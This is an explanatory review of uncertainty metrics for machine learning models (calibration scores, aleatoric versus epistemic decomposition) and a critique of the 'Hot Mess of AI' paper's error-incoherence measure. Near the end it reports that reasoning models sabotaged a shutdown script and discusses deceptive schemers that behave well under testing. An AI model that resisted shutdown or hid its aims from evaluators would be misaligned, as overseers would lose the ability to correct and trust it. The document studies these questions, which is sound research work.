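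They compared three sources of confidence on 455 TriviaQA questions, with correctness labels assigned by hand because automatic labels were often wrong. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Source of confidence | Error rate | AUROC | ECE | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.064 | 0.855 | 0.066 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| P(True) | 0.064 | 0.813 | 0.053 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
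| Stated probability | 0.059 | 0.743 | 0.049 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

AUROC and ECE give opposite rankings. The new metrics don't resolve this disagreement, because ECUAS agrees with AUROC when n = 0 and with ECE when n = 1. The model made fewer than 30 errors, so the small differences in ECE and in the last column may be noise. The differences at n = 0 are much larger, though a few very confident errors could account for much of them. Choosing n at least means deciding explicitly how much such errors matter.

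Estienne and colleagues also object to comparing AUROC or ECE between systems that give different answers. The labels record whether each system's own answers were right, so the comparison is like testing two systems on different datasets, one of which may be easier. The objection applies to the last row of the table, where the model's answers differed slightly, and to many published comparisons of calibration between models.

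ECUAS assumes that users treat confidence as a probability and try to minimise their expected cost. Estienne and colleagues accept that it may not suit someone who sets a rejection threshold by trial and error and doesn't need probabilities. That person needs scores that rank correctly, and AUROC measures ranking more directly.

ECE is still worth reporting, because a combined score doesn't show what went wrong. In one of Estienne and colleagues' image-classification tests, recalibrating the VGG19 network reduced its normalised ECUAS at n = 0 from 0.97 to 0.50. ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.044, while AUROC and the error rate hardly changed. The improvement therefore came from correcting the network's overconfidence, which ECUAS alone would not have made clear.

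ECE is also easy to interpret, since a value of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average across bins. To judge whether the gap is more than noise, readers need the number of bins and the number of answers. A debiased estimate is better for small samples. Readers also need AUROC or the Brier score for the same answers.

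## Separating uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model

A user who sees a calibrated confidence of 0.5 knows to expect an error about half the time, but not why the model is unsure. A model asked to name a medication for type 2 diabetes might alternate between metformin and sulfonylureas because doctors prescribe both, or because it has learned little about diabetes. The first cause is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and would remain after more training. The second is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and could be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reviews attempts to express this distinction mathematically.

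Users want to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart because they call for different responses. A developer with money to label a thousand more images should choose images the model can learn from rather than ones whose labels people disagree on. A filter for unfamiliar inputs shouldn't flag images that are familiar but ambiguous. A chatbot should ask what the user meant if the question is ambiguous, but look up the answer or decline if it lacks the information.

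### Splitting the entropy

The usual method needs several predictions for the same input, often from an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If M members give predictions p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total entropy. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric estimate. I, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, measures how much the members disagree and serves as the epistemic estimate. The reasoning is that if every member is unsure in the same way, the data are probably ambiguous, and if the members are confident but contradict each other, the training data did not determine the answer.

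The two ensembles below have the same total entropy (the parts in the top row add up to 0.70 only because of rounding).

| Ensemble | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Agreeing | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The equation always holds, but labeling its terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is an interpretation. Two members might both predict 0.5/0.5 because neither has learned to tell the two classes apart, and the formula would still count all of their uncertainty as aleatoric.

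### A test on image classifiers

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the two components differ in practice. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods for image classifiers, twelve of which produce the multiple predictions needed to separate the components. For each of the twelve, they computed both components for every test image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlations between the two components across images ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

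Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few training images of the kinds that people find ambiguous, and models therefore learn less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues measured each image's ambiguity without using a model, by taking the entropy of the labels that several people had given it. They correlated this entropy with each method's epistemic estimate, this time computed with a related formula, the Bregman decomposition, which averages the distance of the predictions from a central one. The highest correlation was 0.45, and they concluded that the ImageNet images could not explain correlations of 0.78 or more.

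The 0.45 figure is a weaker limit than it looks. For most methods, even the best uncertainty score correlated only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the annotators' labels, which is supposed to measure ambiguity. If those labels are noisy, the noise would lower every correlation, including the 0.45. It is also awkward that an epistemic estimate can predict disagreement between annotators about as well as the best aleatoric estimates.

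A pair of scores that Mucsányi and colleagues computed separately is better evidence that the correlation is avoidable. For epistemic uncertainty they used the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training classes. For aleatoric uncertainty they used the score from an ordinary network. The rank correlation between the two was 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also the best at distinguishing blurred or otherwise corrupted images from clean ones, and it was unrelated to the annotators' entropy. However, the method uses examples of corruption in training, and here those examples had the same severity as the test images. The Mahalanobis score lost its advantage at the next level of severity and did worse than the ordinary network's score at the two highest. These results show that two useful scores can be nearly uncorrelated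 on the same images, but not that the Mahalanobis score measures epistemic uncertainty in general.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the entropy split lacks discriminant validity in these tests, and a method effect is a likely cause. Both components come from the same predictions, and neither can exceed the total. An easy image with total entropy near zero must therefore have both components near zero, which raises the correlation between them.

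Changing the amount of training data is a more direct test, because it should affect only epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues trained one ensemble on 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and another on all of them. With the full set, the average epistemic estimate on the test images fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as expected. But the aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although the test images were just as ambiguous. Much of the aleatoric estimate from the smaller training set was therefore epistemic uncertainty, since more data removed it.

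Total entropy can still be useful, since most of the methods were good at choosing which images a classifier should decline to label. The results also don't show that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are the same, or that no method can separate them. Both datasets are image classification tasks, and the main experiments used models that had finished training on plenty of data and may have had little epistemic uncertainty left to detect.

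### Questions with a known spread of answers

The split is harder to apply to language models because training several large ones is expensive. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information between answers and model parameters for large language models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that neither sequence probability nor token entropy, which need only a single model, can separate the two kinds of uncertainty on its own.

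Some studies avoid the difficulty through their choice of questions. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that its datasets contain negligible aleatoric uncertainty. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) tests epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar kinds of question and aleatoric uncertainty on familiar ones, where the model should know the answer but may answer wrongly because of random sampling. Aleatoric uncertainty in this sense is a different construct from ambiguity in the data, because it comes from the model's own sampling.

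Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, ran a more direct test with questions that have several right answers. They defined both kinds of uncertainty by comparing the model's distribution of answers, p, with a true distribution, p*:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The cross-entropy between the true distribution p* and the model's distribution p is the total uncertainty, and it is the sum of two terms. H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. This divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two differ more.

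Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia connects each answer with the subject of the question. They used another language model to check that the passages stated the relevant fact. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The table applies their definition to three invented models.

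| Model | Elsa | Anna | Entropy of its answers | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Reverses the two | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Nearly always says Elsa | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The model with the lowest entropy has the highest epistemic uncertainty, and the other two have the same entropy but different epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, for any prediction, a model's epistemic uncertainty is zero under one possible true distribution and large under another, so no score computed from the prediction alone can distinguish the two cases.

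This problem does not arise when a question has only one right answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then −ln p(right answer). If the model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. A model with low entropy can still be confidently wrong, but not very often if it does well on average.

Mutual information has the same weakness as entropy when several answers are right. The disagreeing ensemble in the earlier example has an average prediction of 0.5/0.5. If the true distribution is also 0.5/0.5, its epistemic uncertainty is zero by this definition, although its mutual information is 0.37. If only one answer is right, the agreeing ensemble has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.69 and a mutual information of zero. A defender of mutual information could reply that both members of the disagreeing ensemble are still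 wrong even though their errors cancel, and that their disagreement is worth detecting. In this reply, "epistemic" refers to disagreement between plausible models, whereas in the definition above it refers to the error of the final prediction.

Tomov and colleagues tested these predictions on 468 questions adapted from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer. They sampled 30 answers per question from each of six models, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They scored each estimator by the probability that it ranks two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives results for the base version of Gemma, except for the ensemble, which combines all three base models.

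| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all models and estimators, scores were between 0.49 and 0.65 on the MAQA questions. The AmbigQA scores reached 0.67, which is poor but not quite the "near-random" performance described in the paper's abstract. Many of the AmbigQA questions had almost no spread in their answers, which helps explain the difference. Scores fell as the true entropy rose, and several estimators did worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions.

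Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA's single-answer questions but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA's multiple-answer questions. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often doesn't know any of the right answers and guesses widely, so its high entropy reflects ignorance. A larger model may give varied answers because it knows several right ones. Testing only on single-answer questions would therefore make the estimator appear to improve with model size, even though it gets worse on questions with several answers.

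The main weakness of this test is its reliance on a true distribution. In the *Frozen* example, a model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet the definition gives it the highest epistemic uncertainty, which few users would call ignorance. This matters most for the instruction-trained models, which gave only one answer to most questions. Replacing Wikipedia with two other large collections of text barely changed semantic entropy's score on the MAQA questions (0.55 and 0.53), but this shows only that the collections mention the answers at similar rates. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would converge to these rates with unlimited data. Their proof depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as distance from a true distribution, but not on using Wikipedia.

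Other experiments found related problems without using a true distribution. *MAQA* (2024), the paper that introduced the original dataset, found that the estimators' AUROC fell when questions had several answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), questions with several right answers raised uncertainty scores even when the model answered correctly. Scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers, because models often picked one interpretation and kept to it. Some models' stated confidence was a better indicator of this kind of ambiguity.

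### Ambiguity that a user could remove

A question such as "Who won the race?" differs from one with several right answers because the user can say which race they mean. In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed having a language model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. They treated the mutual information between the clarification and the answer as aleatoric uncertainty, and the average entropy that remained after clarification as epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble methods use the same formula but vary the model instead of the wording, and they treat mutual information as epistemic and average entropy as aleatoric.

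Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object to calling the remaining entropy epistemic. Suppose the question is whether a fair coin will land heads. Clarification changes nothing, so the whole 0.69 remains and counts as epistemic, although no amount of training would reduce it. They propose three components instead:

- Specification uncertainty is the expected improvement from learning what the user meant.
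- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even with a clear question and a perfect model.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the extra error that a better model would avoid.

Suppose "Who won the race?" could equally well refer to two races, and the model knows both winners. All of its entropy (0.69 nats) is then specification uncertainty, and the sensible response is to ask which race the user means. Under the ordinary entropy split, this would count as aleatoric uncertainty, and a developer might conclude that nothing could be done about it.

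To test this, Vashurin and colleagues measured how well each component detected underspecified questions. On 1,000 pairs of questions, each with an intact version and one with information removed, specification uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79. The aleatoric part of an ordinary entropy split, which uses no clarifications, did nearly as well at 0.74 to 0.77. On 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, specification uncertainty had a clearer advantage, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67 compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary aleatoric estimate. The new component is therefore useful for this decision, but even with an AUROC of 0.67 it misses many ambiguous questions.

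Answers may also be a poor way to measure ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that a model may give different answers to two equivalent versions of a question because it doesn't know the subject, which makes the question look ambiguous. Two different meanings can also happen to have the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. The paper instead compares the interpretations without answering them. This method detected ambiguity better in the paper's experiments and required the model to generate much less text.

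### Whether the two-way split is well defined

Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible, or aleatoric, depends on what people are allowed to find out. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of throwing a die. If nobody measures anything about the throw, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric. With the same die, if someone could measure every relevant physical quantity, the result would be predictable and the aleatoric uncertainty would disappear.

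The usual reply is to define aleatoric uncertainty relative to a fixed description of the input. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities given that description. Measuring more about the throw changes the description, which creates a new problem and doesn't refute the answer to the old one. The definition is therefore coherent, but aleatoric estimates from two studies are comparable only if both hold the same information fixed. With a chatbot, the user can change that information by typing another sentence.

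*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy two definitions of "epistemic" in every case, and fixing the input doesn't solve this problem. One definition refers to mutual information, and the other to the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Suppose a hidden switch determines the answer to a question, and nothing in the training data depends on the switch. However much of this data a model sees, both positions remain equally plausible, so the mutual information stays at 0.69 nats, although observing the switch once would reduce it to zero. This uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition but not the second. Researchers can use either definition, but they need to specify which one and what kind of new data they have in mind.

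Researchers now use these terms more loosely. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that epistemic uncertainty has been defined through information, variance and density (roughly, how unusual an input is), and argues that two terms cannot cover all the concepts people need. Ou and colleagues consider the split too crude for language models, though possibly useful as a conceptual foundation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes four dimensions, including uncertainty about the input and variation between sampled answers, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports calls to treat uncertainty as a spectrum. More categories would describe the sources of uncertainty in finer detail, but each would need its own evidence of discriminant validity, which has been hard to establish for the original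 two.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest choosing an estimator for a precisely defined task, such as detecting unfamiliar images, rather than expecting it to measure one kind of uncertainty in every setting. Knowing where uncertainty comes from can still help predict errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about a question's ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. Some of the predictors were trained on questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, and many tasks have no such labels.

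## Variance in errors as a measure of incoherence

A model's errors, like its uncertainty, can be split into mistakes that it repeats and mistakes that vary between attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses such a split to study how advanced AI systems might fail. A system could do harm by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or it could be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Hägele and colleagues compute the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, and call it error-incoherence. Much of the dispute over the paper is about whether that share measures incoherence.

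The hypothesis came from a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, who had run a survey. Five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence, including animals, famous humans, institutions and machine learning models. Six others ranked the same entities by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent, and the paper tests this with measurements of AI models.

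### Bias, variance and their ratio

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10, and a model's four attempts give 12, 14, 12 and 14. The average answer is 13, so the bias is 3. Each attempt differs from that average by 1, so the variance is also 1. The mean squared error is 10, and it splits exactly:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The ratio here is 1/10, or 0.1. A model that answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 has no bias and a variance of 16, so its ratio is 1. Its error is also larger, but the ratio doesn't reflect that. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what kind of errors models make, separately from how many they make.

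Statisticians usually apply this split to variation between training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and varied only what happens when it answers, such as the random choice of words.

For multiple-choice questions, each attempt becomes a list of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Squared distances between these lists give a version based on the Brier score. The paper's main version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

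Average cross-entropy = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is one attempt, and f̄ is a geometric average of all the attempts. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier reasoning models in mid-2025, and the open Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. On GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice benchmarks, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. A check with 100 attempts per question suggested that averages over the whole benchmark stabilize at around 30 attempts, though figures for individual questions may not.

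The other tasks needed different targets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, models edited code for up to 250 messages, and the target was for every unit test to pass. On a set of safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected, the target was the answer the dataset labels as aligned.

For the last task, Hägele and colleagues wrote an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate its steps. They then let each model run for 2,048 steps and measured how far from the lowest point it finished.

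Hägele and colleagues also asked some of the safety questions in open-ended form. Bias can't be measured without a right answer, so they couldn't compute the ratio for these. Instead, they converted the answers to embeddings and measured their average squared distance from the mean embedding. This spread tended to grow with the length of the model's reasoning. This finding is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results, because embeddings can differ with an answer's wording as well as its content, and because the measure doesn't separate errors from acceptable variety.

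### Reasoning length and model size

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every task and for every frontier model. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. On GPQA, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence, and the results on SWE-bench were similar.

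Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, but this was a correlation. Increasing the length directly, through larger reasoning budgets, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer because it is switching between answers, in which case the variation would cause the length.

The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. On the questions with the shortest reasoning, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On those with the longest reasoning, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence rose. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise. In the optimiser task, bias also fell faster than variance as models grew. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better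 than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues checked the reasoning-length result on GPQA with decompositions of KL, the Brier score, and 0/1 error, which counts each answer as right or wrong. Variance grew faster than bias in all three. They computed the ratio only for KL and the Brier score, because the parts of 0/1 error don't add up across questions. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a different answer can be right, so variance sometimes has to count as negative. The agreement shows that the trend doesn't depend on one formula, but all three formulas use the same answers and the same concept of incoherence. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

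### The ratio depends on accuracy

The following arithmetic is not in the paper but follows from its definitions. Suppose a model picks one option on each attempt and is right on a fraction a of its attempts. Each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. A wrong answer therefore differs from the right one in two places, which gives a squared distance of 2, and the error is 2(1 − a). The variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared fractions of attempts that went to each option.

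With two options, the ratio works out as a, the model's accuracy on the question. With four options and an accuracy of 40%, it depends on where the errors fall:

- All the errors on one wrong option: variance = 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48, and 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.40.
- Errors spread evenly over three wrong options: variance = 1 − 0.4² − 3 × 0.2² = 0.72, and 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.60.

In general, if c is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers agree, then

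Error-incoherence = (1 + a − (1 − a)c) / 2

The part that depends on c fits the name well, since the ratio rises when wrong answers differ from each other. But the ratio also rises with accuracy when c stays the same. If a model picks the same wrong option every time it errs, and its accuracy on the question improves from 40% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.90, even though its wrong answers are perfectly consistent before and after.

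This is defensible, because a model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten doesn't hold a fixed misconception. Its remaining mistakes look more like slips, and it is fair to call them inconsistent. But the ratio then measures how often the model gets the question right as much as how its errors relate to each other.

The dependence is weaker over a whole benchmark, because Hägele and colleagues average bias and variance over the questions. With two options, the combined ratio is the average of the questions' accuracies, weighted by their error rates. Suppose two models each average 90% accuracy on 100 such questions. One always fails the same ten questions, so its ratio is 0. The other always gets the same 80 right and guesses at random on the remaining 20, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio therefore provides information that overall accuracy doesn't.

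On SWE-bench the paper uses squared error, and each unit test either passes or fails, so the two-option result applies. A test that passes in 24 of 30 runs has a mean squared error of 0.2, a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Its error-incoherence is 0.8, the same as its pass rate.

### The same dependence in the KL version

The KL version depends on accuracy too, and more abruptly. A probability of zero would make the divergence infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to each probability. The natural logarithm of that number is −27.6, which dominates the calculation when every attempt is a single letter. The geometric average then puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. Unless two answers are almost tied, the ratio is approximately

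(share of attempts that miss the most common answer) / (share of attempts that miss the right answer)

If the right answer is also the most common one, the two shares are equal and the ratio is about 1.

| Accuracy on the question | Wrong answers | Squared-error ratio | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All the same | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | All the same | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 40% | Spread evenly over three options | 0.60 | 1.00 |
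| 60% | All the same | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | All the same | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Once the right answer leads, the KL ratio no longer registers whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

This applies less to the frontier models on GPQA, because their main results come from a format in which they assign a probability to every option. A model that gives the right option 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6 on every attempt has no variance, so its ratio is 0 in both versions. If it instead picks the right letter in 40% of its attempts and the same wrong letter in the rest, its ratio is 0.40 or 0.67, depending on the version. Hägele and colleagues introduced the probability format so that models could indicate uncertainty without switching answers, and found the same trends in both formats.

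The dependence on accuracy might explain some of the results on model size. If a small model answers each question in a hard two-option set correctly 10% of the time and a larger model does so 50% of the time, the squared-error ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.50. If both models always fail the same 5 questions in an easy set of 100, and the small model answers each of the other 95 correctly 80% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time, the ratio falls from 0.63 to 0.16, because most of the larger model's remaining errors are on the 5 questions it always fails. In both examples, the ratio changes only because the larger model is right more often on questions that the small model sometimes got right. The ratio for Qwen3 also rose on hard questions and fell on easy ones.

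Comparing models with the same accuracy on each question would test this explanation. The median split on reasoning length comes close to this, since the longer and shorter attempts had similar accuracy. The explanation is therefore less likely to account for the finding on length than for the findings on size.

Errors in the answer key could also affect the comparison between easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no errors. When the key is wrong and a model always gives the true answer, its error is counted entirely as bias. If wrong keys were equally common among easy and hard questions, they would make up a larger share of the few errors on easy questions, which would lower the ratio there.

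### What the name suggests

The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The first version of the paper called the ratio simply "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong user RobertM argued that the paper and its publicity moved between this technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. In discussions of AI risk, "coherent" usually describes a system that pursues a consistent set of goals, which the ratio doesn't measure. RobertM pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same output counts as extremely coherent by this measure.

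Bias isn't evidence of a goal either, because a model that repeats the same mistake about a chemical reaction has a ratio of 0 on that question, just like a model that consistently resists being disconnected. The safety questions come closer than GPQA to testing what the ratio is meant to measure, but they record what a model says it would do rather than what it does.

A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem, that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably, and an author may want a different story each time. This objection would matter if researchers extended the measure to competitive or creative tasks, where different choices can all serve one goal, but it doesn't undermine results on questions with one right answer.

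One of the paper's co-authors replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The co-author also listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper does not measure, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. An agent that misreads its instructions and acts on the misreading for an hour is highly consistent within that attempt, but its error-incoherence is still high if it misreads them differently on each attempt. The co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems.

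The paper and the blog post now use the term "error-incoherence", although the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still uses "incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. It also adds a paragraph explaining that the method needs well-defined targets and reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. These changes address most of the complaint about the definition. However, the opening summary still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", which encourages readers to treat every consistent error as a sign of a wrong goal.

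The survey has the same ambiguity. Respondents judged how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. That is close to what "coherence" usually means in discussions of AI risk, but very different from variance divided by error. The survey's agreement with some of the experiments is therefore poor evidence of convergent validity.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses "incoherence" in nearly the opposite sense. It tests whether models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability, which links the probability of an event to its probabilities under different conditions. Suppose a model puts the chance of a flood at 60%, but its answers about wet and dry weather imply 40%. *Latent Coherence* calls this gap incoherence if it persists across different wordings of the questions, and calls variation between wordings instability. In the bias–variance split,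 a persistent gap is bias, so it lowers error-incoherence.

### Small errors and large claims

RobertM's other main objection was that the ratio can be high when there is hardly any error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence above 0.99. RobertM asked why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be in a much better position. If it pursued a goal it was not trained for, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time, so the harm would be less likely to add up. He made an exception for models that were trained on the wrong goal. He also argued that a fall in total error doesn't settle the question. AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no comparable effort to control how it divides into bias and variance, and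 the paper is about what the remaining failures of a powerful but imperfect model will look like.

This is a good reason to study the ratio, but not to report it alone. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance than the smaller ones, but in a different proportion. Someone who wants to know how often a model will behave unpredictably needs the variance itself.

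They also disagreed about models that hide their aims. RobertM complained that the paper all but assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well under observation while pursuing a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that schemers fit easily into the framework, because they consistently achieve an outcome their developers don't want, which is bias. That is right about a schemer's harmful behaviour, but, as RobertM added, a schemer might look friendly and "incoherent" during testing. If it answers test questions as well as it can, its few errors could be random slips with a ratio near 1. A high ratio on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about behaviour that the benchmark does not elicit.

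RobertM argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, the ratio fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein thought that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and noted that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison, the survey and the optimiser task, show a robust positive relationship. But the survey records opinions about a different construct, and the optimiser models are tiny and do not use language, so the mixed results from language models deserve the most weight. Sohl-Dickstein's narrower conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, is well supported.

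RobertM also doubted that the optimiser results are relevant to misalignment, because the small models missed the target through lack of ability, not through being optimised for a different one. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in toy systems have often held in much larger models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Those successes are a reason to measure the trend, but the best-known examples predict total error rather than its split into bias and variance, and the Qwen3 results suggest that the trend in that split depends on how difficult the questions are.

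David Johnston, a commenter who defended the paper, argued that variance matters to misalignment. A highly capable model that had learned the wrong goal would usually identify the best way to reach that goal and take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. Failures dominated by variance are therefore some evidence against this scenario. Johnston considered the evidence extremely weak but thought the method was a promising start.

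Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. One is the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. If greater capability removes variance and the first gap, most of the remaining error would come from the second, so they recommend more research on badly specified training objectives. The recommendation is sensible, but it rests more on this reasoning than on the experiments, which were designed to avoid such objectives.

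### Other explanations for the effect of length

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it does not necessarily rise on complex tasks just because models make more mistakes on them, though one commenter thought this obvious. A harder question may lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time, which would lower the ratio. In the experiments, both bias and variance grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster.

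A separate critique on LessWrong accepted the correlation but proposed that it comes from the questions, not the models. A short line of reasoning may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts at the same question would then vary more for any reasoner. The median split controls for a question's overall difficulty but not for this effect, because the number of defensible answers changes with the length of the argument. The distinction matters for the claim that long reasoning makes models less coherent, but not for predicting when errors will vary. Sohl-Dickstein describes the relationship with task length as extremely robust.

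Even if the correlation holds, it may have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another response on LessWrong, argues that the aggregate ratio combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies. Averaging several attempts, though, reduces variance whatever its cause. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, and error-incoherence fell too. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo an action and try again.

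### Measuring contradictions instead of errors

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested coherence without using right answers. They argue that even a coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. Their example of ambiguity is an experiment in which reasoning models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems. Most of this resistance, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared in a later study when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

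Graham and colleagues tried to rule out these causes by writing 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the responses into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together, and the incoherence score was the entropy of this grouping. A model that always refuses, or always says it has no preference, scores 0.

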